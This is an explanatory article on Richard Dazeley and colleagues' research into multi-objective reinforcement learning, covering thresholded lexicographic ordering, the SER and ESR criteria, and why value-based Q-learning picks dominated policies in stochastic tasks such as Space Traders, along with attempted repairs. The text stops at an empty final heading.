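# Richard Dazeley's work on randomness and nonlinear utility in multi-objective reinforcement learning

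## Agents with several objectives, thresholds and two kinds of average

Richard Dazeley is a computer scientist at Deakin University in Geelong, Australia. He works on multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns by trial and error and each action earns a separate reward for each objective, rather than a single reward as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Deakin University's profile *Professor Richard Dazeley* describes him as one of the founders of the field. He worked at Federation University in Ballarat from 2007 to 2018. His main co-authors, Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale, are based there, and Vamplew is the first author of most of the group's papers.

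Safety is one of the group's main reasons for studying several objectives together. "An autonomous car that behaves entirely safely will never go anywhere", Dazeley writes on the Future of Life Institute's page *Richard Dazeley*, so some risk has to be acceptable. A designer wants a car that keeps risk under a limit and, within that limit, gets its passengers home quickly. The group found that a common kind of learning agent can fail at such tasks when the environment is partly random.

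### Vectors, dominance and utility

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution μ over starting states, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R that returns a vector with one number per objective. An episode is one run through the task, and its return is the vector sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is deterministic if it never randomises.

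When policies are scored as vectors, with one number per objective, the scores alone often can't rank them, because one policy may be faster and another gentler. The scores can only rule out policies that nobody would want because another policy dominates them. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

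Choosing within the front requires a utility function f (also called a scalarisation function), which turns a vector of returns into a single measure of how good it is for the user. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), which Dazeley co-authored, requires only that utility rise when one objective increases and none of the others decreases.

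### What a weighted sum gives away

The simplest f is a weighted sum. Applying the weights to each reward as it arrives turns the task into an ordinary single-objective one, so the standard algorithms work again. But fixed weights let a gain in one objective offset a loss in another at a constant rate. If the agent can always gain more progress, then enough progress will outweigh any amount of harm. With a heavier weight on safety, it takes more progress to outweigh the same harm, but still a finite amount.

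Take three invented driving policies, with scores from 0 to 1, and an owner who insists on at least 0.6 for safety.

| Policy | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Timid | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The owner wants the moderate policy. If safety has weight w and progress has weight 1 − w, the rash policy scores highest for every w below two-thirds, and the timid one for every w above it. At two-thirds those two tie at about 0.63, while the moderate policy scores 0.60. So no choice of weights selects the moderate policy, although neither of the others dominates it. It lies in what the literature calls a concave region of the Pareto front.

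In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues, including Dazeley, used this limitation to argue against *Reward is enough*, a much-discussed paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. *Reward is enough* proposed that maximising reward can account for all of intelligence, and stated that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew's group accepted the second point but replied that weighted combinations cannot reach every good compromise. They also objected on grounds of safety. *Reward is enough* describes an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble and so learns to use tools, persuade people and found a pebble-collecting company. The group thought this agent closely resembled the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

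Three years earlier, in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) had compared ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI and found that all of them require decisions that take account of several factors which may conflict. In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, an honours thesis that Vamplew and Foale supervised, Ding (2022) argues against weights more bluntly, calling it "simply unacceptable" to attach a weight to an ethical constraint.

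In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley examine a possible defence of single-number rewards, in which the designer computes the nonlinear utility outside the agent and gives it the result as one number. They consider a utility that depends on a threshold. An objective can reach its threshold and later fall below it again, so the designer cannot score anything until the episode ends. The agent then receives zero at every step but the last, which slows learning. In a random environment, it also needs a running total for each objective to act well, and if it has those totals, it may as well learn from them directly.

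Most of this argument is about efficiency. It suggests that using a single number is awkward but doesn't rule it out. The group also admits that MORL generally needs more computation and that its algorithms have had far less tuning. One reader of the post asked what the approach offers beyond splitting the reward signal into several channels. The best answer is probably what the agent can do with those channels, and a rule with a threshold is the clearest example.

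### Thresholded lexicographic ordering

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) is the nonlinear rule that the group uses most: first reach the threshold on one objective, then maximise another. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, the group's central paper on the subject, define it as a way of comparing two vectors. With a threshold T on the first objective:

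1. Replace each first component by T if it exceeds T. The vector with the larger result wins.
2. If those results are equal, the vector with the larger second component wins.
3. If the second components are equal as well, the larger original first component wins.

With a threshold of 0.6, the three cars' safety scores become 0.5 for the rash policy and 0.6 for both the moderate and timid ones. The rash policy is eliminated on safety, and the moderate policy then beats the timid one on progress, by 0.5 to 0.1. A plain lexicographic rule, which maximises safety and looks at progress only to break ties, would have chosen the timid car. TLO gives no credit for safety above the threshold. This matches an idea from the safety literature that Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) discuss as satisficing in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which is that an agent that stops pursuing an objective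 once it has enough has less reason to cause side effects.

The reply to "Reward is enough" stresses that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. This is true of orderings without thresholds. For TLO, the central paper concedes that a discontinuous function can represent the ordering if the designer can assume the range of values that each objective takes. The discontinuity is the more important point, because safety scores of 0.599 and 0.601 are almost equal but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

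### Utility of the average, average of the utilities

When chance is involved, one policy produces different returns in different episodes, and someone has to decide whether to average before or after applying f. Write rₖ for the reward vector at step k and E for the average over episodes. The expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average of the utilities of single episodes:

ESR = E[ f( Σ γᵏ rₖ ) ]

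The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average return:

SER = f( E[ Σ γᵏ rₖ ] )

These are the formulas as Ding and colleagues give them; the central paper prints the two equations under each other's names.

ESR suits a patient weighing a treatment's chance of a cure against its side effects, because the patient goes through it once and gains nothing from a good average across other patients. SER suits a factory that makes several products and has a warehouse, because the mean daily output of each product is what matters, and a day devoted entirely to one product does no harm.

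Suppose that each day the factory makes either four units of one product or four of the other, with equal probability, and f is the smaller of the two amounts. Average production is (2, 2), so the SER is 2. One of the amounts is zero every day, so the ESR is 0. If f is instead the sum of the two amounts, the SER and ESR are both 4. They are equal for any linear utility because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, or w · E[R] = E[w · R], where R is the return. A designer therefore has to choose between them only when utility is nonlinear, as it is when a threshold replaces the weights.

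SER and ESR may not be the only possible criteria. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper co-authored by Vamplew, adds a third, which applies f to the reward at every step and then sums the results. Its example is an employer who schedules staff to work with toxic substances. The harm from a single heavy dose, from a month's total and from a long-run average follows a different curve in each case, and a responsible employer has to consider all three together. Neither SER nor ESR alone accounts for all three.

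### Q-learning with vectors

Most of the group's experiments use value-based methods. These learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state, and pick the action with the best estimate. Q-learning is the standard example. After each step, it moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. This update is based on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the value of the next state.

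With several objectives and a nonlinear f, an agent can't simply store Q-values as vectors and use f to choose the best one, because the utility of the summed rewards need not equal the sum of their separate utilities. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a function that penalises distance from an ideal point of (3, 3). An agent that collects (0, 3) and then (3, 0) reaches the ideal point exactly, for a utility of 0. Scored separately, the two rewards have utilities of −1.515 each, which add up to −3.03.

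The agent therefore has to remember what it has already collected. Vamplew and Foale (2026) give an example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between another (4, 0) and another (0, 4), and utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the opposite one and scores 4 every time, while an agent that sees only the current state guesses right in half the episodes and averages 2. The usual remedy is an augmented state, which combines the state of the environment with a record of the reward gathered so far in the episode.

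Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that the group revised in April 2026, give the full algorithm. It keeps a Q-vector for every pair of augmented state and action. Each episode starts with the running total P at zero, and each step t then goes as follows:

1. Take the chosen action, and observe the reward vector Rₜ and the next state.
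2. Add the discounted reward to the total: P ← P + γᵗRₜ.
3. Form the new augmented state from the next state, P and γᵗ⁺¹.
4. For every available action, estimate the return of the whole episode: V = P + γᵗ⁺¹Q.
5. Apply f to each V. The highest utility marks the greedy action; the agent usually takes it and sometimes tries another in order to explore.
6. Move the old Q-vector a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards Rₜ plus γ times the Q-vector of the greedy action.

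The full version also passes part of each correction back to earlier steps of the episode. Step 5 applies f to the past and the expected future together, while the update at step 6 uses plain vectors, which are still additive.

Step 3 corrects the group's earlier work, which had joined only the state and P. Those two are enough when γ equals 1, but not when rewards are discounted. Suppose γ is 0.9, the threshold on the first objective is 5, and the agent has earned nothing so far. An action that yields 6 on that objective adds 5.4 if taken after one step, which meets the threshold, but only 4.86 if taken after two, which misses it. The state and P are the same in both cases, yet the right action can differ. The augmented state therefore needs to include the time-step too. The revised paper suggests storing it as γᵗ, which stays between 0 and 1 however long the episode runs.

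The memory has a practical drawback that went unmentioned for years. An ordinary agent needs no rewards after training, but Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state must keep receiving them in use, or it loses track of P. This is easy in a video game. A robot's rewards, however, may have come from thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors that nobody plans to install in a customer's kitchen. Vamplew and Foale propose substituting a learned model of the rewards, but a model that predicts averages would give (2, 2) for the random first payment in their example, and the agent would again not know what it had received.

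Outside researchers have been cautious about this family of methods, even with the augmented state. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the few earlier approaches to lexicographic tasks as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Without randomness, the method works. Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test in which the agent steers a submarine across a grid from the shore to one of ten treasures on the sea floor. Each step gives a reward of −1 on the time objective, and reaching a treasure gives a reward equal to its value on the other. The nearest treasure is one step away and has a value of 1, so its return is (−1, 1). The most valuable treasure has a return of (−19, 124).

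Maximising a weighted sum can find only those two outcomes. The treasure of 50, for example, takes 14 steps to reach. If one unit of treasure is worth c steps, this treasure beats the nearest one only when its 49 extra units outweigh 13 extra steps, so c must exceed 0.27. It beats the richest only when the 5 steps saved outweigh the 74 units lost, so c must be below 0.07. No value of c meets both conditions, and the same is true for every other treasure between the extremes, because the front lies below the straight line between its two ends.

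In the central paper, Vamplew and colleagues gave a TLO agent a threshold of −16 on time, which makes (−14, 50) the best permitted outcome. They ran two versions of the agent twenty times each, with 10,000 learning episodes per run and no discounting. The version that used accumulated reward as well as the current state converged to the treasure of 50. The version that used only the current state did very badly on treasure.

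An agent with no record of the past can go wrong when, after 13 steps, the submarine is directly above the treasure of 50. The right move is down, but the treasure of 124 is only 6 steps away, and the agent compares just −6 with the threshold of −16. It turns right and finishes at −19, which breaches the threshold. Learning then carries the effect of this choice back into the Q-values of earlier states. Near the shore, almost all the steps still lie ahead, so the Q-values correctly predict that heading right ends in a breach. The agent therefore takes one of the small treasures close to the start, staying within the time limit but missing nearly all the treasure it could have collected.

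Deep Sea Treasure also shows that a policy can meet a threshold under SER and still break it on individual voyages. An agent that alternates between the two extreme policies averages (−10, 62.5), which is better than (−14, 50) in both objectives and well within the threshold of −16. Yet every second voyage takes 19 steps. If the threshold must hold on every voyage, this policy fails. Even a user who cares about averages may dislike such variation. The central paper gives the example of a fishing company that has storage problems after large catches and unhappy customers after small ones. The group therefore often looks for the SER-optimal deterministic policy, which has the highest SER among policies that never randomise. In Deep Sea Treasure this policy is also the best under ESR, because a deterministic policy there brings the same return every time. With random rewards or transitions,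 the best deterministic policy can differ between the two criteria.

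## How random rewards and random transitions break the standard method

The reward for an action can be random, as can the state the action leads to. Vamplew and colleagues studied the two cases separately. They found a way for Q-learning to cope with random rewards, but both their new method and the standard one failed when transitions were random.

### Random rewards

Their random-reward task has two steps. The agent's first action always leads to the same second state, with a reward of either (1, 0) or (3, 0), each equally likely. The agent then picks one of five actions, A to E, and the episode ends. A gives the smallest reward on the first objective and the largest, 10, on the second. E gives the largest reward on the first objective and none on the second. C lies between them, at (2.5, 6). The user wants at least 4.4 on the first objective and, subject to that, as much as possible on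 the second.

Randomness makes no difference to an agent that uses a weighted sum. Depending on the weights, it always takes A, always takes D or always takes E, and it never learns to choose B or C. For a TLO agent, the best behaviour depends on which average the user cares about.

| Behaviour | Mean return | First objective in single episodes |
|---|---|---|
| E after a reward of 1, A after a reward of 3 | (4.6, 5) | Never below 4.4 |
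| Even mix of A and D | (4.4, 7.5) | Often below 4.4 |
| Always C | (4.5, 6) | 3.5 or 5.5 |

The first row is the best policy under ESR. After a reward of 1, only E brings the total up to 4.4. After a reward of 3, every action does, so the agent can take A. Every episode reaches the threshold, but in half of them the agent earns nothing on the second objective.

If only the mean matters, the agent can do better by tossing a coin between A and D. Its mean on the first objective is then exactly 4.4, and its mean on the second rises from 5 to 7.5. But many episodes miss the threshold, and the second objective varies between 10 and 5.

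Some users, like the fishing company with its uneven catches, would dislike those swings. Vamplew and colleagues therefore describe a third aim besides ESR and SER, which is to maximise SER while limiting how much returns vary between episodes. In Deep Sea Treasure, a user with this aim might alternate between the treasures of 3 and 50, for a mean return of (−9.5, 26.5). Alternating between the two extreme treasures brings far more treasure on average, but returns vary much more between voyages.

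Looking for the SER-optimal deterministic policy is a simple version of this aim. In the random-reward task, the group's answer is to always choose C, which earns 6 on the second objective every time. But the environment still causes variation, and half of the episodes end at 3.5 on the first objective.

"Always C" is also the best answer only among policies that fix one action for each state of the environment. A policy that also depends on the first reward could use it as a coin flip, taking D after a 1 and A after a 3. This policy is deterministic, but its mean is (4.4, 7.5), the same as for the mix.

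### Accumulating expected rewards

The standard algorithm cannot find "always C". It adds up the rewards the agent has actually received, so the running total P is 1 or 3 on the first objective when the agent reaches the second state. The agent then chooses E or A depending on P, which is the ESR policy. But under SER, the agent has no reason to act more cautiously after a bad start to one episode, because good starts in other episodes make up for it.

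Vamplew and colleagues' new algorithm estimates the average immediate reward for each action in each state and adds these estimates to P instead of the actual rewards. In this task the estimate for the first step settles at (2, 0), so P is (2, 0) in every episode. A and B then fall short of 4.4. C reaches 4.5 and gives more reward on the second objective than D or E, so the agent chooses C.

Vamplew and Foale later noticed a practical benefit of the change. This kind of agent already learns a model of average rewards during training, and it can keep using that model to get P after deployment. Under SER, unlike ESR, averages are what the agent needs.

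The group ran the standard and new algorithms 20 times each. Each run had 1,000 learning episodes, followed by 200 test episodes without learning or exploration. The standard agent learned the ESR policy. The new agent learned to always choose C in 19 of its 20 runs. In two runs, unlucky test rewards lowered its measured mean to below 4.4.

In the remaining run, the first reward happened to average 1.891 during learning instead of 2. Adding C's 2.5 gives 4.391, just under the threshold. Because of this error of about 0.1, the agent rejected C and always took D, which earns 5 on the second objective instead of 6.

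The new algorithm works here because every episode passes through the same second state, so a single total of expected rewards can describe the average over all episodes. This no longer holds when chance decides which states the agent reaches.

### Space Traders

The group first reported the problem with random transitions in a preprint, *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Its example is a small invented task called Space Traders, which the central paper also uses. The agent starts on its home planet, A, carries a shipment to planet B and returns home with the payment. It chooses one of three routes for each leg. The direct route is fairly short, but space pirates may intercept the ship. The indirect route avoids them but takes longer. Teleporting takes no time but fails more often than either. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

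| From | Route | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 1.00 | (0, −12) | none | (0, −12) |
| A | Direct | 0.90 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
| A | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | Indirect | 1.00 | (1, −10) | none | (1, −10) |
| B | Direct | 0.90 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

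The first objective gives a reward of 1 when the agent gets home safely and 0 otherwise, so its average over many episodes is the share of missions that succeed. The second is the time taken, as a negative number. The user wants missions to take as little time as possible, provided at least 88% succeed.

The agent chooses one of three routes on the outward leg and one of three on the return, so there are nine deterministic policies. Each has a two-letter name, with the first letter for the outward route and the second for the return.

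| Policy | Mean return | Reaches 0.88? |
|---|---|---|
| II | (1, −22) | Yes |
| ID | (0.9, −19.9) | Yes |
| IT | (0.85, −12) | No |
| DI | (0.9, −14.5) | Yes |
| DD | (0.81, −12.61) | No |
| DT | (0.765, −5.5) | No |
| TI | (0.85, −8.5) | No |
| TD | (0.765, −6.715) | No |
| TT | (0.7225, 0) | No |

For DI, the outward leg takes 5.5 on average. Nine in ten missions then reach planet B and take another 10 to get home, so the average total is 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5.

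DI is the best of the three policies that reach 0.88. It also dominates ID, because both succeed in 90% of missions and DI's time is 5.4 lower. Both policies take the direct route once, but that route saves more time on the way out, where DI uses it, than on the way back. A mission that fails early also wastes less time than one that fails near home.

A TLO agent chooses ID even when its Q-values are perfectly accurate. At planet B it rejects Teleport, whose success value of 0.85 is below the threshold. Direct and Indirect both pass, at 0.9 and 1. Any surplus above the threshold doesn't count under TLO, so the agent takes Direct because it is faster.

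This choice determines the Q-values at planet A. If the agent always returns by the direct route, going out directly is worth (0.81, −12.61), teleporting out is worth (0.765, −6.715), and going out indirectly is worth (0.9, −19.9). Only the indirect route meets the threshold, so the agent takes the slow indirect route out and the risky direct route back (ID). ID was the most common result in the group's trials, though errors in the learned values led some runs to other policies.

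The tables show that the same procedure picks a dominated policy for every threshold above 0.765 and up to 0.9, not just 0.88. It picks IT instead of the better TI for thresholds up to 0.85, and ID instead of the better DI above that.

### Missions that never reach planet B

The agent makes the mistake at planet B. It earns nothing on the success objective during the outward trip, so P is 0 on that objective whichever route it took. The agent therefore always compares the success rate of the return leg alone with 0.88.

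The success rate the agent actually needs on the return leg depends on the outward trip. After the indirect route, every mission is still under way, so a return leg that succeeds 88% of the time is enough. After the direct route, only 90% of missions are still under way, and the return leg must succeed with probability 0.88 / 0.9, or about 0.978, for 88% of all missions to succeed. The direct return, at 0.9, is too risky, so the agent should take the indirect one. After teleporting, the required rate would be 0.88 / 0.85, which is more than 1, so no return route can meet the target.

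The augmented state includes the time spent so far, which is 6 after a successful direct trip and 12 after an indirect one, so an agent could work out which route it had taken. But the time spent affects only the time objective, and it adds the same amount to all three options at planet B. P contains no information about missions that the pirates stopped, because any agent at planet B is on a mission that got through. Accumulating expected rewards doesn't help either, since the expected success reward on the outward leg is also 0.

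Vamplew and colleagues trace the failure to local decision-making, which means choosing an action from what is known at the current state, without regard to episodes that never reach it. Q-learning depends on local decisions, assuming that the agent can find the right action for each state separately and that these actions together make a good policy. Under SER with a threshold, however, whether a risk at planet B is acceptable depends on how many missions have already failed elsewhere.

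Space Traders has only two steps, and the group designed it to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in realistic tasks. But readers can check the result by hand, and because the calculation assumes exact Q-values, longer training cannot fix the problem.

### An earlier discovery in planning

Three researchers at Arizona State University had described the same difficulty in 2007. They worked on probabilistic planning, where a program knows the probability of each outcome in advance and computes a plan before acting. Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, in *Model-Lite Planning*, give an example that begins with an action of cost 1. With probability 0.2 it leads to a rare branch, and with probability 0.8 to a common one. Each branch offers two sub-plans:

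- In the rare branch, sub-plan 1 always succeeds and costs 50, while sub-plan 2 succeeds half the time and costs 10.
- In the common branch, sub-plan 3 succeeds 75% of the time and costs 30, while sub-plan 4 gives up, at no cost.

| Sub-plans | Expected cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 35 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 27 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 4 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0.1 |

Bryce's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Planning Under Uncertainty* (2007), adds the requirement that the plan succeed with probability at least 0.6. The lowest-cost plan that qualifies combines sub-plans 2 and 3, at a cost of 27. A planner that applies the test to each branch separately will reject sub-plan 2, because its success probability is only 0.5, and choose sub-plans 1 and 3, at a cost of 35. Sub-plans 2 and 3 qualify together because the rare branch, where sub-plan 2 is used, occurs only one time in five,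 and sub-plan 3 exceeds the requirement by more than enough to cover the shortfall. A planner that considers only cost will choose sub-plans 2 and 4, which together succeed only one time in ten.

Bryce argues that, in general, whether a plan meets the threshold depends on the entire plan. A planner cannot choose a sub-plan for one branch without knowing how likely that branch is and what the plan does in the others. His and his colleagues' search algorithm therefore keeps every undominated sub-plan at each branch, combines them backwards to the starting point and applies the threshold only there. The algorithm needs to know the transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent does not know.

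Vamplew and colleagues credit the three planning researchers with this analysis and remark that MORL researchers had largely overlooked it. They added the consequence for reinforcement learning and an example in which the agent's choice is worse than in the planning case. None of the four plans above dominates another, so the planner who pays 35 at least gets a higher chance of success, whereas the Space Traders agent takes extra time and gets nothing in return.

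Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), who are outside the group, have since described the difficulty for other nonlinear utilities in *AETDICE*. They explain that under SER the contribution of any action depends on the average return of the whole policy, so an agent cannot improve the policy one state at a time. Their example uses the sum of the logarithms of the two objectives, a smooth utility that ranks policies by the product of their average returns. The best single action scores 16 on this product. Two other actions score 9 each, but an even mix of them scores 25, so the value of each depends on how often the agent takes the other. This utility has no threshold, which shows that the dependence between choices can arise without a sudden jump in utility.

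### Why ESR does not help

Under ESR, an augmented state gives the agent enough information to choose locally, because each episode is evaluated separately and the agent knows what has happened in it so far. But switching to ESR would also change what the threshold means.

A single mission either succeeds or fails, so its success score is 1 or 0. Requiring at least 0.88 in every episode therefore means requiring 1, which only policy II guarantees. Its return is (1, −22), so missions take about 50% longer than under DI. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.99 would lead to the same policy, so the user could not specify how much risk is acceptable. Vamplew and colleagues consider SER the more natural choice here because a required success rate applies to many missions.

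They also describe sub-plans 1 and 3 as the ESR solution to the planning example, because each passes the 0.6 threshold. Strictly, this applies the threshold to each branch rather than to each episode. Sub-plan 3 still fails one time in four, and no available plan succeeds every time.

Replacing the threshold with a fixed penalty for each failed mission would make the utility linear, so ESR and SER would agree and local choices would work again, but no penalty makes DI the best policy in Space Traders. If the penalty equals 90 units of time, the total of time and penalties averages 22 for both TI and II, and 23.5 for DI. With a higher penalty, II has the lowest total. With a lower one, TI does, or TT if the penalty is below about 67. DI lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, like the moderate driving policy that no choice of weights could select.

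Even when a suitable penalty exists, it can be hard to choose. In the planning example, sub-plan 2 has the lower cost if the penalty for failure is 79, but sub-plan 1 does if the penalty is 81. Bryce objects that a designer would already have to know the costs of the alternative plans to choose the right penalty, and would then have little need for an automated planner.

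## Attempts to repair the method, and alternatives to it

After finding the fault, the group looked for a repair that would keep the basic form of Q-learning. Ding and colleagues tested three repairs on Space Traders, where the SER-optimal deterministic policy is DI (direct out, indirect back), with a 90% success rate and an average time of 14.5. For comparison, they also ran the unrepaired method, in the version that accumulates expected rewards. Each setting had 20 runs of 20,000 episodes. A run counted as successful if the agent rated DI best at the end.

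Streaks of good or bad luck also disturb Q-values. In its main comparison, the group separated this problem from local decision-making by lowering the learning rate steadily from 0.01 to zero, so that luck late in training had little effect. With these steadier estimates, the unrepaired agent mistakenly chose ID in all 20 runs.

The group also built two variants of Space Traders to test the repairs. One delays the failure of a mission, and the other swaps the times of the two legs. The table shows how many of 20 runs found the best policy. A dash means the group reported no test.

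| Method | Original task | Delayed failure | Swapped times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0 | – | – |
| Penalty for failure | 20 | 0 | – |
| MOSS | 20 | – | 0 |
| Choice of a whole policy | 20 | 20 | 19 |

### A penalty for failed missions

The simplest repair changes the rewards but not the algorithm. A failed mission now receives −1 on the success objective instead of 0, and a completed one still receives 1. A policy with success rate p therefore averages p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the threshold of 0.88 becomes 0.76.

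The direct route out now has an expected success reward of −0.1, because one ship in ten fails, and the agent includes this −0.1 in its total when it chooses a return route at planet B. An indirect return adds 1, for a total of 0.9. A direct return adds 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. The agent therefore returns by the indirect route and chooses DI at planet A, as it did in all 20 runs.

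This success depends on the particular numbers in Space Traders. The agent adds the full value of the return leg to its −0.1, although only 90% of missions fly that leg. After a direct trip out, it accepts any return route that succeeds at least 93% of the time, but the route actually needs to succeed about 97.8% of the time. At planet B, the agent would therefore accept a return route with a 95% success rate, which would bring the overall rate down to 85.5%.

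The group's own counterexample adds a third state, C, between the choice of the direct route out and the failure of the mission, so that the −1 arrives a step later. An agent that reaches planet B by the direct route then has an accumulated expected reward of 0, as in the original task. The agent chose ID in all 20 runs.

This rules out only one principle of reward design. A designer could instead penalize the direct route by 0.1 on departure, which has the same average effect and would bring DI back. But the designer would need to know each route's risk in advance, which the agent is supposed to learn from experience.

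### Counting the missions that never arrive

Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS) changes the algorithm, so that the agent takes account of episodes that never reach the current state. Besides its Q-values, the agent keeps running estimates of three quantities for each state:

- p, the share of episodes that reach the state
- P, the average reward collected by the time they reach it
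- E₀, the average return of the episodes that miss it

It then estimates what each action a would mean for the average over all episodes, and applies the threshold to the result:

U(a) = p · (P + Q(a)) + (1 − p) · E₀

At planet B, P and E₀ are both 0 on the success objective, so U is p times the success rate of the return route. If ships always go out by the direct route, p is 0.9. A direct return then scores 0.81, which is below the threshold, while an indirect return scores 0.9 and meets it. MOSS found this policy, DI, in all 20 runs.

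The variant with swapped times keeps the success rates the same but exchanges each outward route's time with that of the matching return route. The best policy is now ID, which yields (0.9, −15.5), while DI yields (0.9, −18.7). MOSS still chose DI in all 20 runs.

To find ID, the agent has to accept a direct return after an indirect trip out. Every indirect trip out reaches planet B, so p should be 1 and the direct return should score 0.9. But MOSS calculates p from all training episodes, including those in which the agent explored a riskier outward route. The direct return meets the threshold only if p is at least 0.88 / 0.9, or about 0.978. If the agent explores the direct and teleport routes equally often, p falls below that figure once they make up 18% of episodes. The agent then wrongly rejects the direct return. With an indirect return, the direct route out is the fastest that meets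 the threshold, so the agent settles on DI.

This also makes the 20 successes on the original task less impressive, because MOSS chose the indirect return in both tasks, and that choice was correct only in the original.

The group also tried a two-phase version, described in Ding's thesis, that gathered statistics only while following the policy the agent currently rated best. It failed too. One possible reason, unrelated to exploration, is that a method that reconsiders one state at a time can get stuck even with perfect statistics. For example, if the agent currently follows DI in the task with swapped times, changing only the return route takes success below 0.88, while changing only the outward route either does the same or lengthens the average mission to 22. The agent would have to change both routes together to reach ID.

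### Committing to a whole policy

The last repair removes local decisions by having the agent pick one of the nine deterministic policies before departure and follow it until the episode ends. The group calls these policies "policy-options", after "options", the reinforcement learning term for courses of action that last several steps. The agent learns an average return for each policy and applies TLO to the nine averages. It found the best policy in every run of the original task and of the variant with delayed failure, and in 19 of 20 runs of the variant with swapped times.

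This is good evidence that local decision-making caused the earlier failures, because the agent still learned from experience and used the same threshold. But the method is impractical because there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies for |A| actions in each of |S| states. With three actions, two states give nine policies, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The agent has to try each policy often enough to tell a success rate of 0.85 from one of 0.88.

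Ding and colleagues speculate that an agent could commit to a plan only through the random parts of a task and change plans in states where the outcome of every action is certain. That might help where randomness is rare, but Space Traders has no state in which every action has a certain outcome.

They also discuss K-learning, which Vincent published in 2024. It bases Q-values and a new set of K-values on the entire trajectory so far rather than only the current state. K-learning finds the SER-optimal policy in most runs on the central paper's tasks. But storing its values in a table takes memory that grows exponentially with the number of states, so it has much the same problem as policy-options.

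### Mixing policies

All of these methods look for a deterministic policy, but a user who cares only about averages can do better by mixing policies. If the trader uses TI (teleport out, indirect back) on 65% of missions and II on the other 35%, the average return is (0.9025, −13.225), which Pareto-dominates DI's (0.9, −14.5). An 80/20 mix gives (0.88, −11.2), which just meets the threshold and takes 23% less time than DI. This is the best mix of the nine policies.

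Ordinary single-objective learning is enough to find both component policies, TI and II, because a fixed penalty for each failed mission can make either one optimal. No such penalty can make DI optimal.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) explains that when policies can be mixed, the Pareto front consists of corners and the flat stretches between them. Each corner is the best outcome for some weighted sum of the objectives, so a deterministic policy without memory can reach it. Mixtures of these policies reach the rest of the front. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this approach in a footnote, but restrict their study to deterministic policies because some applications may require them.

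### Constrained Markov decision processes

Outside MORL, researchers have long studied the same kind of task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises one average return while keeping the average of a second quantity within a limit. Space Traders fits this description, with failed missions as the second quantity and 12% as the limit. The only real difference from TLO is that when no policy can stay within the limit, TLO gets as close to the threshold as it can, whereas the constrained problem has no solution.

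If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program solves such problems. Let x be the share of missions that take each route from planet A, and y the share of all missions that take each route from planet B. The program for Space Traders is to minimise the average time

12x(I) + 5.5x(D) + 10y(I) + 7.9y(D)

with no share negative, subject to three conditions:

1. x(I) + x(D) + x(T) = 1
2. y(I) + y(D) + y(T) = x(I) + 0.9x(D) + 0.85x(T)
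3. y(I) + 0.9y(D) + 0.85y(T) ≥ 0.88

The second condition sets the proportion of missions leaving planet B equal to the proportion that reached it. The third applies the threshold to all missions, including those that failed on the way out, which Q-learning could not do at planet B. The solution is x(T) = 0.8, x(I) = 0.2 and y(I) = 0.88. The trader teleports out four times in five, takes the indirect route otherwise, and always returns by the indirect route. This is the 80/20 mix again, with an average time of 11.2.

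Kim and colleagues use the same kind of shares, known as a visitation distribution, for utilities without a hard threshold. Average returns are linear in these shares, so if the utility is concave (roughly, extra reward brings diminishing benefit), finding the best policy becomes a convex problem, in which any local maximum is also global. Their algorithm, AETDICE, works from a fixed set of recorded episodes and doesn't need the transition probabilities.

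### When a policy must be deterministic

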